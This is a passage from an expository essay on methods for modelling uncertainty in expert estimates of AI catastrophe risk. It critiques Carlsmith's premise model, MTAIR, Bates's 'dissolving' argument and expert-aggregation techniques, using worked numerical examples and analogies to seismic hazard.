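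The product of these medians is about 0.2%, so a model centred on them would have started from a risk more than forty times lower than 9.15%. When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, their median was 1%. The product of the medians is therefore too low to summarise their overall view, although it was too high for Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters, finding their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and their record on such long-term questions unproven. Carlsmith also saw the sixth premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% against the original 95%, as largely a question of ethics. Someone can expect AI to take power from humanity and still think the resulting future would be good. A curve fitted to answers on that premise therefore reflects differences in values as well as in predictions.

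### Gaps in the description

Martin and colleagues describe the fit clearly enough for a reader to repeat it on a clean set of answers, but the reviewers' answers were messier. The model shows blank results for a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept the six-part breakdown, and the article doesn't explain which of their answers still went into the curves. Answers such as "much less than 1%" have no log-odds until someone replaces them with a number, as with the zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The choice of number matters because the log-odds of 0.5% and 0.005% differ by 4.6.

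It is also unclear exactly which reviewers are in the sample. The article dates the reviews to August 2022, but Carlsmith first posted them in December 2021 and added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, a month before the article came out. It is also unclear whether the article's two plots use the same reviewers. If they don't, that could explain the difference between 17% and 15%. The model is public, so a user can inspect its formulas and try other selections.

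### Weights for outside-view arguments

All of this assumes that the six premises are a good way to think about the problem. Martin and colleagues also allow for outside-view arguments, which compare AI catastrophe with other cases or predictions instead of working through the steps that would lead to it. They discuss five comparisons:

- **A second species.** Humans displaced other animals through intelligence, and more intelligent AI might displace humans.
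- **Earlier predictions of catastrophe.** Many were wrong, in some cases because forecasters underestimated how hard people would work to prevent a disaster they could see coming.
- **The most important century.** It would be surprising if the present happened to be the decisive period in history, although economic growth is unusually fast and can't continue at this rate for more than a few thousand years.
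- **Futurism.** Long-range forecasts that rely on abstract concepts, and get no feedback from events, may be unreliable.
- **Transformative technology.** People have often overestimated how much a new technology would change the world.

Users consider these arguments and enter a credence between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the arguments imply no risk and 1 means that they imply certain catastrophe. They then choose how much weight to give the six-premise model. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a weight of 3 makes the six-premise model count three times as much. Within that model, users can also give more weight to particular reviewers or to their own answers.

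The article doesn't give the formula for combining the two views, but the weights suggest a weighted average. Suppose the six premises give a risk of 5% and a user's outside-view credence is 20%. With a weight of 3 on the premises and 1 on the outside view, the combined estimate is (3 × 5% + 20%) / 4 = 8.75%. With equal weights it is 12.5%. If the premises gave only 0.1%, weights of 3 and 1 would still produce 5.1%, nearly all of it from the outside view, however carefully the user had studied the premises.

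Someone who had run a workshop on the model commented under the article that participants wanted equal weights, which would give the outside view more influence than the default setting. One of their reasons was that financial markets did not seem to expect transformative AI soon. Equal weights raise the estimate if the user's outside-view credence is above the result from the six premises, and lower it if the credence is below that result.

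These weights can count the same doubt twice, as can the allowance for a flawed argument. Carlsmith tried to allow for two outside-view doubts when choosing the six probabilities: specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. The reviewers may have made allowances of their own.

### A spread around one's own estimate

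Martin and colleagues caution that meta-uncertainty around a user's own answers differs from the spread across experts' answers, because it means being "uncertain about what your own beliefs are". They think this idea is less far-fetched than it sounds for unprecedented events, where even an expert is likely to feel that their numbers are unreliable.

Carlsmith's footnote contains a rare measurement of this kind of uncertainty. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. That is a range of 2.4 in log-odds. The reviewers' products, even without Thorstad's, run from 0.4% to 43.5%, a range of 5.2 in log-odds. If Carlsmith had used the reviewers' disagreement to describe this personal wavering, the spread would have been more than twice as wide as the observed one.

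## What other ways are there to build the second layer?

MTAIR fits a separate curve to experts' answers to each question and draws from each curve independently, so a simulated expert can hold a combination of opinions that no real expert holds. The curves also describe what experts say, which may differ from what the evidence supports. Other methods avoid one or both of these problems, but each requires its own assumption.

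### Drawing whole experts

The simplest way to avoid mixing different people's opinions is to keep each person's answers together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* when they estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. Their model, built at SaferAI, multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack.

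The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They answer alone, discuss the results as a group, and then answer again. They don't have to agree. For each quantity they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability, and a closely related curve to answers about amounts such as damage.

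In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the values from that expert's curves. The result is an equal-weight mixture of the experts' complete views.

Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 90% while another gives each 10%. Drawing one expert at random and using both of their answers produces 81% half the time and 1% the other half, with a mean of 41%. Drawing the answer for each step independently can also pair one expert's 90% with the other's 10%, which produces 9% half the time and lowers the mean to 25%. With six steps, the mean is 27% when drawing whole sets of answers and 1.6% when drawing each answer independently.

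Independent draws can also make the risk estimate too high. If one expert gives 90% and then 10%, and the other gives 10% and then 90%, they agree that the overall risk is 9%, but independent draws again average 25%. However, for the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered every question, keeping each reviewer's answers together raises the mean from 5.6% to 11.2%.

This method can use only complete sets of answers. Three of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers would drop out, including Soares, the most pessimistic about the overall risk, and the reviewer who was the most optimistic after Thorstad. Unlike a fitted curve, the method also adds no opinions between or beyond those of the panel. An analyst could fit a joint curve to all six questions, with a correlation for each pair, but that means estimating 15 correlations from nine people. Fitting one curve to the nine overall risks is more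 practical, but it doesn't show which premise people disagree about.

Keeping each expert's answers together doesn't link the errors within those answers either. An expert who is unsure how skilled the attackers are might think it equally likely that two steps both have a 30% chance of success or that both have a 70% chance. The average chance of getting through both steps is then 29%, but separate draws from the expert's two curves would give 25%. Murray and colleagues can represent such a common cause as an extra variable that influences both steps, but they don't add correlations where nobody has identified the cause.

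### Nested simulations

Murray and colleagues simulate only the uncertainty about the model's inputs. After drawing values for those inputs, they calculate the expected damage directly and leave out random variation from year to year. They mention a two-level simulation as the alternative and say they omitted it to keep a first version simple.

In a two-level or nested simulation, an outer loop picks an expert, or a set of values from that expert's curves. An inner loop then simulates the outcome many times with those values fixed. Each pass of the outer loop produces a separate distribution of outcomes, and the analyst can compare these distributions to see disagreement.

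For a yes-or-no event, the inner loop is unnecessary because the expert's probability is already the expected share of runs in which the event happens. The loop can even distort the estimate. If an expert puts the risk at 0.1% and the loop has 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a catastrophe, and the expert's estimate will then appear to be zero.

The inner loop is useful when experts estimate a rate or an average. Suppose three experts expect 1, 2 and 4 serious AI incidents a year, and that incidents happen independently. An analyst wants to know the chance of a year with five or more.

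| Expected incidents per year | Chance of five or more in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 37.1% |
| Average | 14.2% |

A simulation of the parameters alone would never reach five, because no expert expects that many on average. Anyone who read its output as a forecast for next year would put the chance of reaching five at zero instead of 14%.

The simulation by Murray and colleagues supports statements about expected damage, such as 90% confidence that it exceeds $1 billion a year. They also want to state the probability that damage in a year exceeds a given sum, but that would require the inner loop. They acknowledge that their ranges cover only uncertainty about the mean, and that this probably understates the total risk if a few enormous losses account for much of the damage.

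### Stated probabilities as noisy readings

Both kinds of simulation take the experts' opinions as they are. An analyst who wants a distribution for the right probability can instead treat each opinion as an imperfect measurement of that probability, as Paaß does. According to Paaß, Lindley and colleagues first proposed second-order distributions in 1979 as a way to pool a committee's opinions.

The result depends on what kind of noise the analyst assumes. With independent, bell-shaped noise in log-odds, the estimates of 1%, 10% and 60% gave a central value of 11% and a two-thirds range from 3% to 33%. For experts who have learned from a number of cases, Paaß suggests instead treating a stated probability as a count. If each of the three had observed 100 cases, they would have seen 1, 10 and 60 catastrophes, a total of 71 in 300 cases. An analyst who started with no preference for any value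 would then arrive at about 24%, with a two-thirds range of only 21% to 26%.

The second calculation is much more precise, but it is inconsistent with the answers. If the true rate were 24%, the chance of seeing at least 60 catastrophes in 100 cases would be less than one in a trillion. There is also no natural number to use in place of 100, because nobody has observed any cases of existential catastrophe.

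Druzdzel and van der Gaag's *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (1995) offers a method for experts who are reluctant to give numbers. The method turns whatever one expert is willing to say, such as a limit or a comparison, into constraints, and treats every probability distribution that satisfies them as equally likely. It could be used for the reviewer of Carlsmith's report who answered "much less than 1%". If the analyst reads that answer as anything from 0% to 1%, its average is 0.5%.

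However, the result can depend mostly on the equal-likelihood assumption rather than on the expert's judgment. Suppose an expert gives no information, and the analyst distinguishes three outcomes: catastrophe by 2100, catastrophe later, and no catastrophe. Treating all ways of dividing 100% among them as equally likely gives an average of 33% for catastrophe by 2100. With only two outcomes, catastrophe by 2100 or not, the average would be 50%.

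A different objection is to treating disagreement mainly as noise. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) argues that people's probabilities often differ because they have different information, and that this matters more than measurement error. For example, two experts might both start at 1%, then each find a separate piece of evidence that is 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and move to 10%. Treating their answers as noisy readings gives a best estimate of about 10%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at 55%.

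AI experts mostly read the same arguments, so an analyst should hesitate to combine their estimates as though each expert had private evidence. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration, for example, had already shared much of their evidence.

### Errors that experts share

Experts who read the same arguments may also make the same mistakes. Winkler allows for this in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to how dependent the experts are. If n experts each have an error variance of s², and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the error in their average is:

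s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n

One can think of each expert's error as the sum of a shared part, with variance r·s², and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging n experts divides the variance of the personal part by n but does not change that of the shared part. The variance of the average therefore never falls below r·s², however many experts the analyst asks.

With r = 0.5, the remaining variance is s² with one expert, 0.67 s² with three, 0.55 s² with ten, and 0.505 s² with a hundred. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses the same point as an equivalent number of independent experts, n / (1 + (n − 1) r). For r = 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than two.

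The scatter of the experts' answers reflects only the personal part of their error, (1 − r)·s², because the shared error moves every answer by the same amount. So for a given scatter, the higher the correlation an analyst assumes, the more the experts' total error must exceed that scatter.

The table applies this to the three experts, and to 300 experts whose answers have the same average and standard deviation (2.5 in log-odds). If the analyst starts with no preference for any value, each range has roughly a two-thirds chance of containing the quantity in question.

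| What the range describes | 3 experts | 300 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of one more expert like these, ignoring doubt about the centre | 1% to 59% | 1% to 59% |
| Average opinion of all such experts | 3% to 33% | 9% to 12% |
| Right answer, if r = 0 | 3% to 33% | 9% to 12% |
| Right answer, if r = 0.2 | 2% to 45% | 3% to 30% |
| Right answer, if r = 0.5 | 0.7% to 68% | 1% to 59% |
| Right answer, if r = 0.8 | 0.07% to 96% | 0.08% to 95% |

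A larger survey measures the average opinion more precisely but doesn't change the spread of opinion. It is much less informative about the right answer unless the experts' errors are nearly independent. The confidence intervals published around a panel's median belong with the second row, because they account for the choice of participants but not for a mistake that all of them share.

For 300 experts, the range for the right answer is as wide as the spread of opinion when r = 0.5, because the shared and personal parts of the error are then equally large. Someone who treats the spread of a large group's opinions as uncertainty about the right answer implicitly assumes a correlation of about 0.5. That may be reasonable, but the experts' answers don't support 0.5 over 0.2 or 0.8.

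Evidence from other fields suggests that correlations between experts can be high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* forecast how many pages of advertising the magazine would sell. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

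An analyst can't simply use such figures for r. Forecasts may correlate because the forecasters are right, and two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 without making any errors. Estimating r requires many questions with known answers, so it can't be done from a single question about extinction.

Broomell and Budescu also explain why independent experts are hard to find. They model an expert's forecast as a weighted average of several clues plus noise. Two experts who rely on entirely different clues will still make similar forecasts if those clues rise and fall together. For example, one AI researcher might follow scores on programming tests and another might follow scores in mathematics, but both sets of scores reflect the same general progress.

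Elicitation procedures can add to the dependence. Murray and colleagues give all their experts the same background material and let them discuss their first answers, which spreads good information but may also spread mistakes. In a test of their review process, they replaced three of twelve estimates with false ones and warned the reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but proposed 60% for a best guess that the team had changed from 50% to 85%. The 60% could be an independent opinion, or the false number may have raised it.

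Murray and colleagues also have a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, to save human experts' time. The five profiles may give varied answers, but they all come from one model with the same training history. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works through a similar case, in which twelve evaluators were trained so similarly that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their answers reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel looks precise while remaining almost as biased as one member.

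### Groups within the panel

Assuming the same correlation between every pair of experts is crude, since people from the same school of thought probably share more errors. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, group experts by the reasons they give. The experts see one another's estimates and reasons over several anonymous rounds and revise their own. A hierarchical model (one with several nested levels) then combines the final answers.

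For an unknown quantity, each expert's central estimate varies around a group average, and the group averages vary around an overall average. The lowest level is a named decision maker's prior opinion, which the experts' answers update. The final distribution therefore represents that person's beliefs, whereas an equal-weight average may not represent anyone's. Wilson and colleagues build a similar model for one-off events, where each expert gives a single probability.

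The grouping affects how much a crowded school of thought counts. Suppose nine experts share one line of reasoning and say 1%, while three share another and say 20%. Averaging all twelve in log-odds gives 2.2%, and averaging the two schools gives 4.8%. A hierarchical model gives a result in between, close to 4.8% if the analyst thinks most of the error comes from the shared lines of reasoning, and close to 2.2% if the analyst thinks individual error matters more.

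With only two schools, however, the data provide little evidence of how much schools tend to differ. The decision maker has to estimate that variation from two averages, so the estimate depends largely on their prior opinion. Finding a third independent line of reasoning would help, but asking another hundred people from the same two schools would not.

Wilson and colleagues tested their model for quantities on 45 studies in a database at Delft University of Technology. It scored better than individual experts, equal weighting and Cooke's weighting method. This is good evidence for the approach on measurable engineering and scientific questions. An extinction estimate would need their version for one-off events. They illustrate that version with a question about whether a pump will fail in a flash flood, but the example doesn't test its accuracy.

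Groups can also differ in how extreme their answers are. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) gives each group of forecasters a multiplier that shows whether its probabilities are too far from 50% or too close to it. This builds recalibration into the model, but this method, too, needs a series of questions to estimate the multiplier.

### Weights from test questions

If some experts are better than others, an analyst may not want to draw them with equal chances. Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to test questions. With 20 questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value below their 5th percentile, nine between that and their median, nine between their median and their 95th percentile, and one above it.

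Cooke scores an expert by the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four places scores about 0.62. An expert with 5 in each place scores about 0.00014, because half of the true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only a tenth should have. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are. If both experts' ranges are equally informative, the first expert gets more than 4,000 times the weight of the second.

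Such steep scores help explain why, as Wilson and colleagues describe, the method often gives all the weight to very few experts or even to one. When one expert has all the weight, the variance between experts in the result is zero, even though the experts still disagree.

For existential risk, the choice of weights could matter more than everything else in the model. If the experts who estimate 1%, 10% and 60% get weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the average risk is 7.8%, but with weights of 10%, 10% and 80% it is 49.1%. An analyst would need strong evidence that the test questions measure the right skill before using them to set the weights.

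That evidence is lacking. Wilson and colleagues say that choosing suitable test questions is challenging even in ordinary applications, and there are no past human extinctions to ask about. Questions about AI progress could be used instead, but someone can forecast test scores well and still misjudge whether humanity would survive a hostile AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting by accuracy would probably not have changed the average much.

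Equal weights are not neutral either, since the result still depends on whom the organisers invited. But they are easy to understand, and a reader can check how the result changes if one expert counts double. Where no relevant test exists, making that check is a better use of effort than applying a precise scoring rule to doubtful questions.

### How earthquake engineers do it

Earthquake engineers have treated the two layers separately for decades. The lower layer is a hazard curve, which shows how many times per year the shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. The upper layer consists of competing scientific models of where earthquakes occur and how shaking travels. Engineers arrange these models in a logic tree with a weighted branch for each one, and every path through the tree produces its own hazard curve. This method resembles a nested simulation that samples whole models,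 except that engineers can calculate the lower layer instead of simulating it.

They report the results as a mean curve and several percentile curves. For example, models with 84% of the weight predict less frequent shaking than the 84th percentile curve shows. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of the guidelines for these studies, notes that much or most of a study's effort would have to go into handling uncertainty.

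The guidelines arose from a disagreement about that upper layer. Around 1990, the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory both assessed seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, recount that the two teams' median curves were broadly similar. Livermore's mean hazard was much higher, however, because its range of models was wider.

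A wider spread raises the mean because frequencies can't go below zero but can be many times the median. If the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). That is 1.6 times the median if σ is 1, and 7.4 times if σ is 2. Two teams can therefore agree on the median and still get very different means, just because one is more uncertain than the other.

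Allin Cornell, an engineer who analysed the two studies, proposed correcting studies with a poorly supported spread by multiplying their median by the ratio of mean to median from better-supported studies. Engineers can do this because they have many comparable studies, but nobody has a set of well-supported extinction estimates to take the ratio from.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared 30 such studies, nearly all for nuclear sites. At a fixed annual frequency, the natural logarithm of the predicted shaking usually has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 across models, so the 84th percentile is about 1.8 to 3.3 times the 16th. In Livermore's study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the standard deviation was 0.9 to 1.2, roughly twice the average.

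Converting these figures to disagreement about frequency, using the slopes of the hazard curves in the 30 studies, gives a standard deviation of very roughly 0.5 to 2 in the logarithm of frequency. The three invented experts have a standard deviation of 2.5 in log-odds, which is nearly the same scale for small risks. The real superforecasters' answers about AI varied far more widely than the invented experts' answers.

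Following the formal guidelines made little difference to the average width of the distributions, though studies that didn't follow them varied more from one to another. Uncertainty fell over time at most sites with repeated studies, but at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 on one measure of shaking when a much more thorough study replaced a preliminary one. A narrow distribution may only mean that the analysts have not yet considered enough models. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest comparing new studies with these typical widths, but warn that analysts could become anchored to them.

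Engineers still differ over which curve to use. Some design for the mean and some for the 84th percentile. Suppose a regulator allows severe shaking at most once in 10,000 years, and a study has these three models:

| Weight | Average interval between severe shaking |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1,000,000 years |
| 45% | 100,000 years |
| 10% | 1,000 years |

The mean frequency is about once in 9,500 years, so the site narrowly fails. The median and the 84th percentile are both once in 100,000 years, so the site passes easily by either measure. Almost all of the mean comes from the model with the least weight, and a supporter of percentiles would object that one doubtful model shouldn't settle the design. A supporter of the mean would reply that the 84th percentile would stay the same even if that model predicted severe shaking every ten years, and that a safety engineer would surely want to know about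 such a prediction.

The choice between basing a design rule on the mean and basing it on a fixed percentile matters most for rare, severe shaking. For moderate shaking, the mean is often close to the median, but Aldama-Bustos and Douglas point out that it tends to move towards higher percentiles, such as the 84th, as the shaking becomes rarer.

Even here, the border between the layers is partly a modelling choice. A simple model treats many details of an earthquake as random, while a more detailed model predicts them, which replaces some of that randomness with uncertainty about which prediction is right. But the lower layer does contain a frequency, and small earthquakes and instrument records provide evidence about it. In an estimate of existential risk, an expert's degree of belief takes the place of that frequency. A 10% on the 84th percentile curve would then mean that experts with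 84% of the weight put the risk below 10%, not that there is an 84% chance that some physical rate of extinction is below 10%.

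## Does adding the second layer make the risk look smaller?

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about the risk from AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people at most tasks) at 15% if someone builds one, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its direction. Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) argues that forecasters overestimate this risk because they ignore the uncertainty in their own probabilities. Including that uncertainty, Bates estimated the risk at about 1.6%. If the argument is right, adding a second layer lowers the estimated risk as well as showing disagreement.

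### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates surveyed readers of three online communities with an interest in AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The six steps resemble Carlsmith's premises, except that respondents assumed that someone builds AGI, and a new step covered deliberate misuse.

| Step, if the earlier ones hold | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
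| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 57.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |

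These averages are geometric means of odds. To calculate one, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), multiplies the odds from all n answers, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result. For the three experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60%, the geometric mean of odds gives 10.6%, while the ordinary arithmetic mean is 23.7%.

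Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one multiplied six answers, one drawn at random from the respondents' answers to each step. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The products had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6% and an arithmetic mean of 9.65%.

Bates presents this as a fall from 18.7% without uncertainty to 1.6% with it, but the method of averaging also changes. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of the answers to each step and multiplying those means. The 9.65% is an arithmetic mean of products. Because the computer drew each answer independently, it should match the product of the six arithmetic means. When a reader asked, Bates calculated that product and got 9.74%. The small difference probably comes from missing answers and chance.

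The geometric averages are higher because most answers were above 50%, and averaging log-odds gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. For answers of 60%, 90% and 99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 92%. Multiplying six such steps gives 33% with the arithmetic mean and 59% with the geometric mean. So the drop from 18.7% to 9.65% is due to using a different average, and would have happened without any simulation.

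The table shows how much depends on what one averages. Some of the figures come from Bates's replies to readers.

| What goes into the average | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, multiplied after averaging | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| The 5,000 simulated products | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| The product of each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk | 23.2% | not reported |

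The arithmetic mean is about 9.7% both before and after the simulation. The mean is higher for respondents' own products because the simulation draws each answer independently, which breaks the link between one person's answers, as it did with Carlsmith's reviewers.

Bates treats the simulated products as possible worlds and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. On that reading, the overall probability of catastrophe can't be 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points. For someone who accepts the simulation, the right figure is the arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

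It is also doubtful that the products represent worlds. Suppose every respondent puts the overall risk at 50%. They might all think survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Or they might all think AI is either easy to control, with a 1% risk, or very hard to control, with a 99% risk, and have no idea which. Their survey answers would be the same in either case, but only in the second would they believe in low-risk and high-risk worlds. Bates's claim that the risk is below 3% in about half of worlds is therefore a claim about combinations of survey answers.

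### Low products are common, but high ones make up for them

Bates is right that the typical product falls as the answers become more varied. Six draws of 60% give a risk of about 5%. Four draws of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give about 1.3%, because multiplying by 100% can't make up for the low draw.

A smaller example shows why this doesn't lower the average. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. In the last column, catastrophe instead happens unless two safeguards both hold, and each safeguard's probability of holding is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

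| The two probabilities | Chance of this combination | Risk if catastrophe needs both steps | Risk if survival needs both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 25% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% and 90%, in either order | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% and 90% | 25% | 81% | 19% |
| Mean | | 25% | 75% |
| Median | | 9% | 91% |

Someone who gave each step 50% would also put the risk at 25%. Adding the second layer leaves the mean at 25% but lowers the median to 9%. Three-quarters of the combinations have a risk below 10%, but the remaining quarter has a risk of 81%, which is enough to keep the mean at 25%. With two safeguards, the second layer again leaves the mean unchanged, at 75%, but raises the median to 91%.

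So to someone who judged the danger by the median, uncertainty would seem to make the world safer in one model and more dangerous in the other. Martin and colleagues, who reproduced Bates's effect in the MTAIR model, ask why being less sure of one's beliefs should make the world safer, and whether more research would then make catastrophe more likely. They conclude that the effect is an illusion, because the mean of a product is E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y). If the steps' probabilities vary independently, the covariance is zero and the average risk stays the same, however widely each probability varies. If they rise and fall together, the second layer raises the average risk.

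Merely rewording the premises doesn't reverse the effect. An analyst could turn each of Carlsmith's premises into its opposite, such as "there will not be strong incentives to build these systems", and subtract each probability from 100%. Catastrophe would still require all six original premises to be true, so the mean and median risk would stay the same, with or without a second layer. The effect reverses only under a different theory of the danger, in which a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

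### When the mean does move

In MTAIR's own results, the mean does fall slightly as the spread grows, because the model keeps each premise's median fixed. When a logit-normal curve is centred on 80%, there is far more room below the centre than above it, so widening the curve pulls its mean down towards 50%. A curve centred on 40% has its mean pulled up, also towards 50%. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are above 50%, and the net effect is a lower product. With the same standard deviation in log-odds for all six premises, the results are roughly these:

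| Standard deviation in log-odds | Mean risk with Carlsmith's inputs as medians |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2.5 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| Growing without limit | 1.6% |

In the limit, every premise is either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with equal chances, whatever probability Carlsmith gave it. All six are then true with probability (1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6%. The match with Bates's headline figure is a coincidence. If survival instead depended on six safeguards all working, the same procedure would push the mean risk towards 63/64, or 98.4%, even if it also started at 5%.

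The median moves much more. In MTAIR's plot it drops from 5% to about 0.75%, and it would keep falling towards zero if the spread grew further.

Whether an analyst should accept the drift in the mean depends on what the original numbers represent. If Carlsmith would bet on a premise at 80%, that figure already averages over any doubts about it, so a curve that represents those doubts should have a mean of 80%. The mean risk then stays at 5.1%, however wide the curves are. If 80% is the median answer from a panel, the panel's mean may well be lower, and replacing the median with the mean can justifiably change the result. But the analyst can calculate that mean directly from the answers instead of taking it from a fitted curve.

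### Why the effect is real for the Fermi paradox

Bates took the method, and the word "dissolving", from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is the conflict between expecting the galaxy to contain many civilisations and seeing no sign of them. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

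Sandberg and colleagues start with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When a computer draws the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

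The average number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, so the uncertainty again leaves the mean unchanged, but it raises the chance that there are none. If N is the expected number of civilisations in a given draw, that chance is about e^(−N). It is close to 1 when N is near zero and practically zero when N is 100, so raising N to a million barely reduces it further. Draws with a very large N therefore keep the mean high, but they can't offset the draws with N near zero, where the galaxy is probably empty.

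The real estimates show the same pattern. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly picked a published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together, as Bates later did with survey answers. The mean was 53 million civilisations, the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one. When they used distributions based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of an expected number below one was 52%. Someone who had seen only the mean would be astonished that we have found no sign of other civilisations.

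For AI risk, the quantity of interest is the probability of catastrophe, which is the average over the possibilities. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. If the coin instead set the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%, someone who had not seen the result should put the chance of extinction at 18%, the average of the two. Martin and colleagues likewise say that the Fermi question concerns a quantile, while the question about catastrophe concerns a mean.

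A question about AI can still behave like the Fermi question if it involves many chances for the same thing to happen. Suppose the risk is a constant 2% a year. The chance of surviving a century is then about 13%. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, its average is still 2%, but the chance of surviving the century rises to about 51%, because there is a 50% chance that the annual risk is zero. Uncertainty about the annual risk therefore lowers the risk over a century in this case. An analyst who has only estimates for the whole century doesn't need to make this adjustment, because those estimates already give the risk over the century.

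### Which average suits a group of experts?

Averaging over possible worlds is different from pooling opinions. The probabilities of separate worlds combine arithmetically by definition, but experts' opinions are also evidence, which an analyst may have reason to weigh differently.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If exactly one expert has a well-founded probability and the analyst has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is correct. For two experts at 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%, whereas averaging their log-odds gives 3.2%.

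The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100% when they should. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One commenter proposed scaling the results so that they total 100%. The reply was that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

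The two averages also respond very differently to extreme answers. If the lowest of the three experts' estimates falls from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 10.6% to 0.5%. A supporter of the arithmetic mean would object that one careless expert can drive the geometric mean almost to zero. A supporter of the geometric mean would reply that a careful expert who says one in a million must have strong evidence, and that this evidence barely affects the arithmetic mean.

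Bates's result was sensitive in this way. A reader suggested leaving out the most extreme answers, and removing the lowest tenth of the answers to each step raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates acknowledged this as an important limitation.

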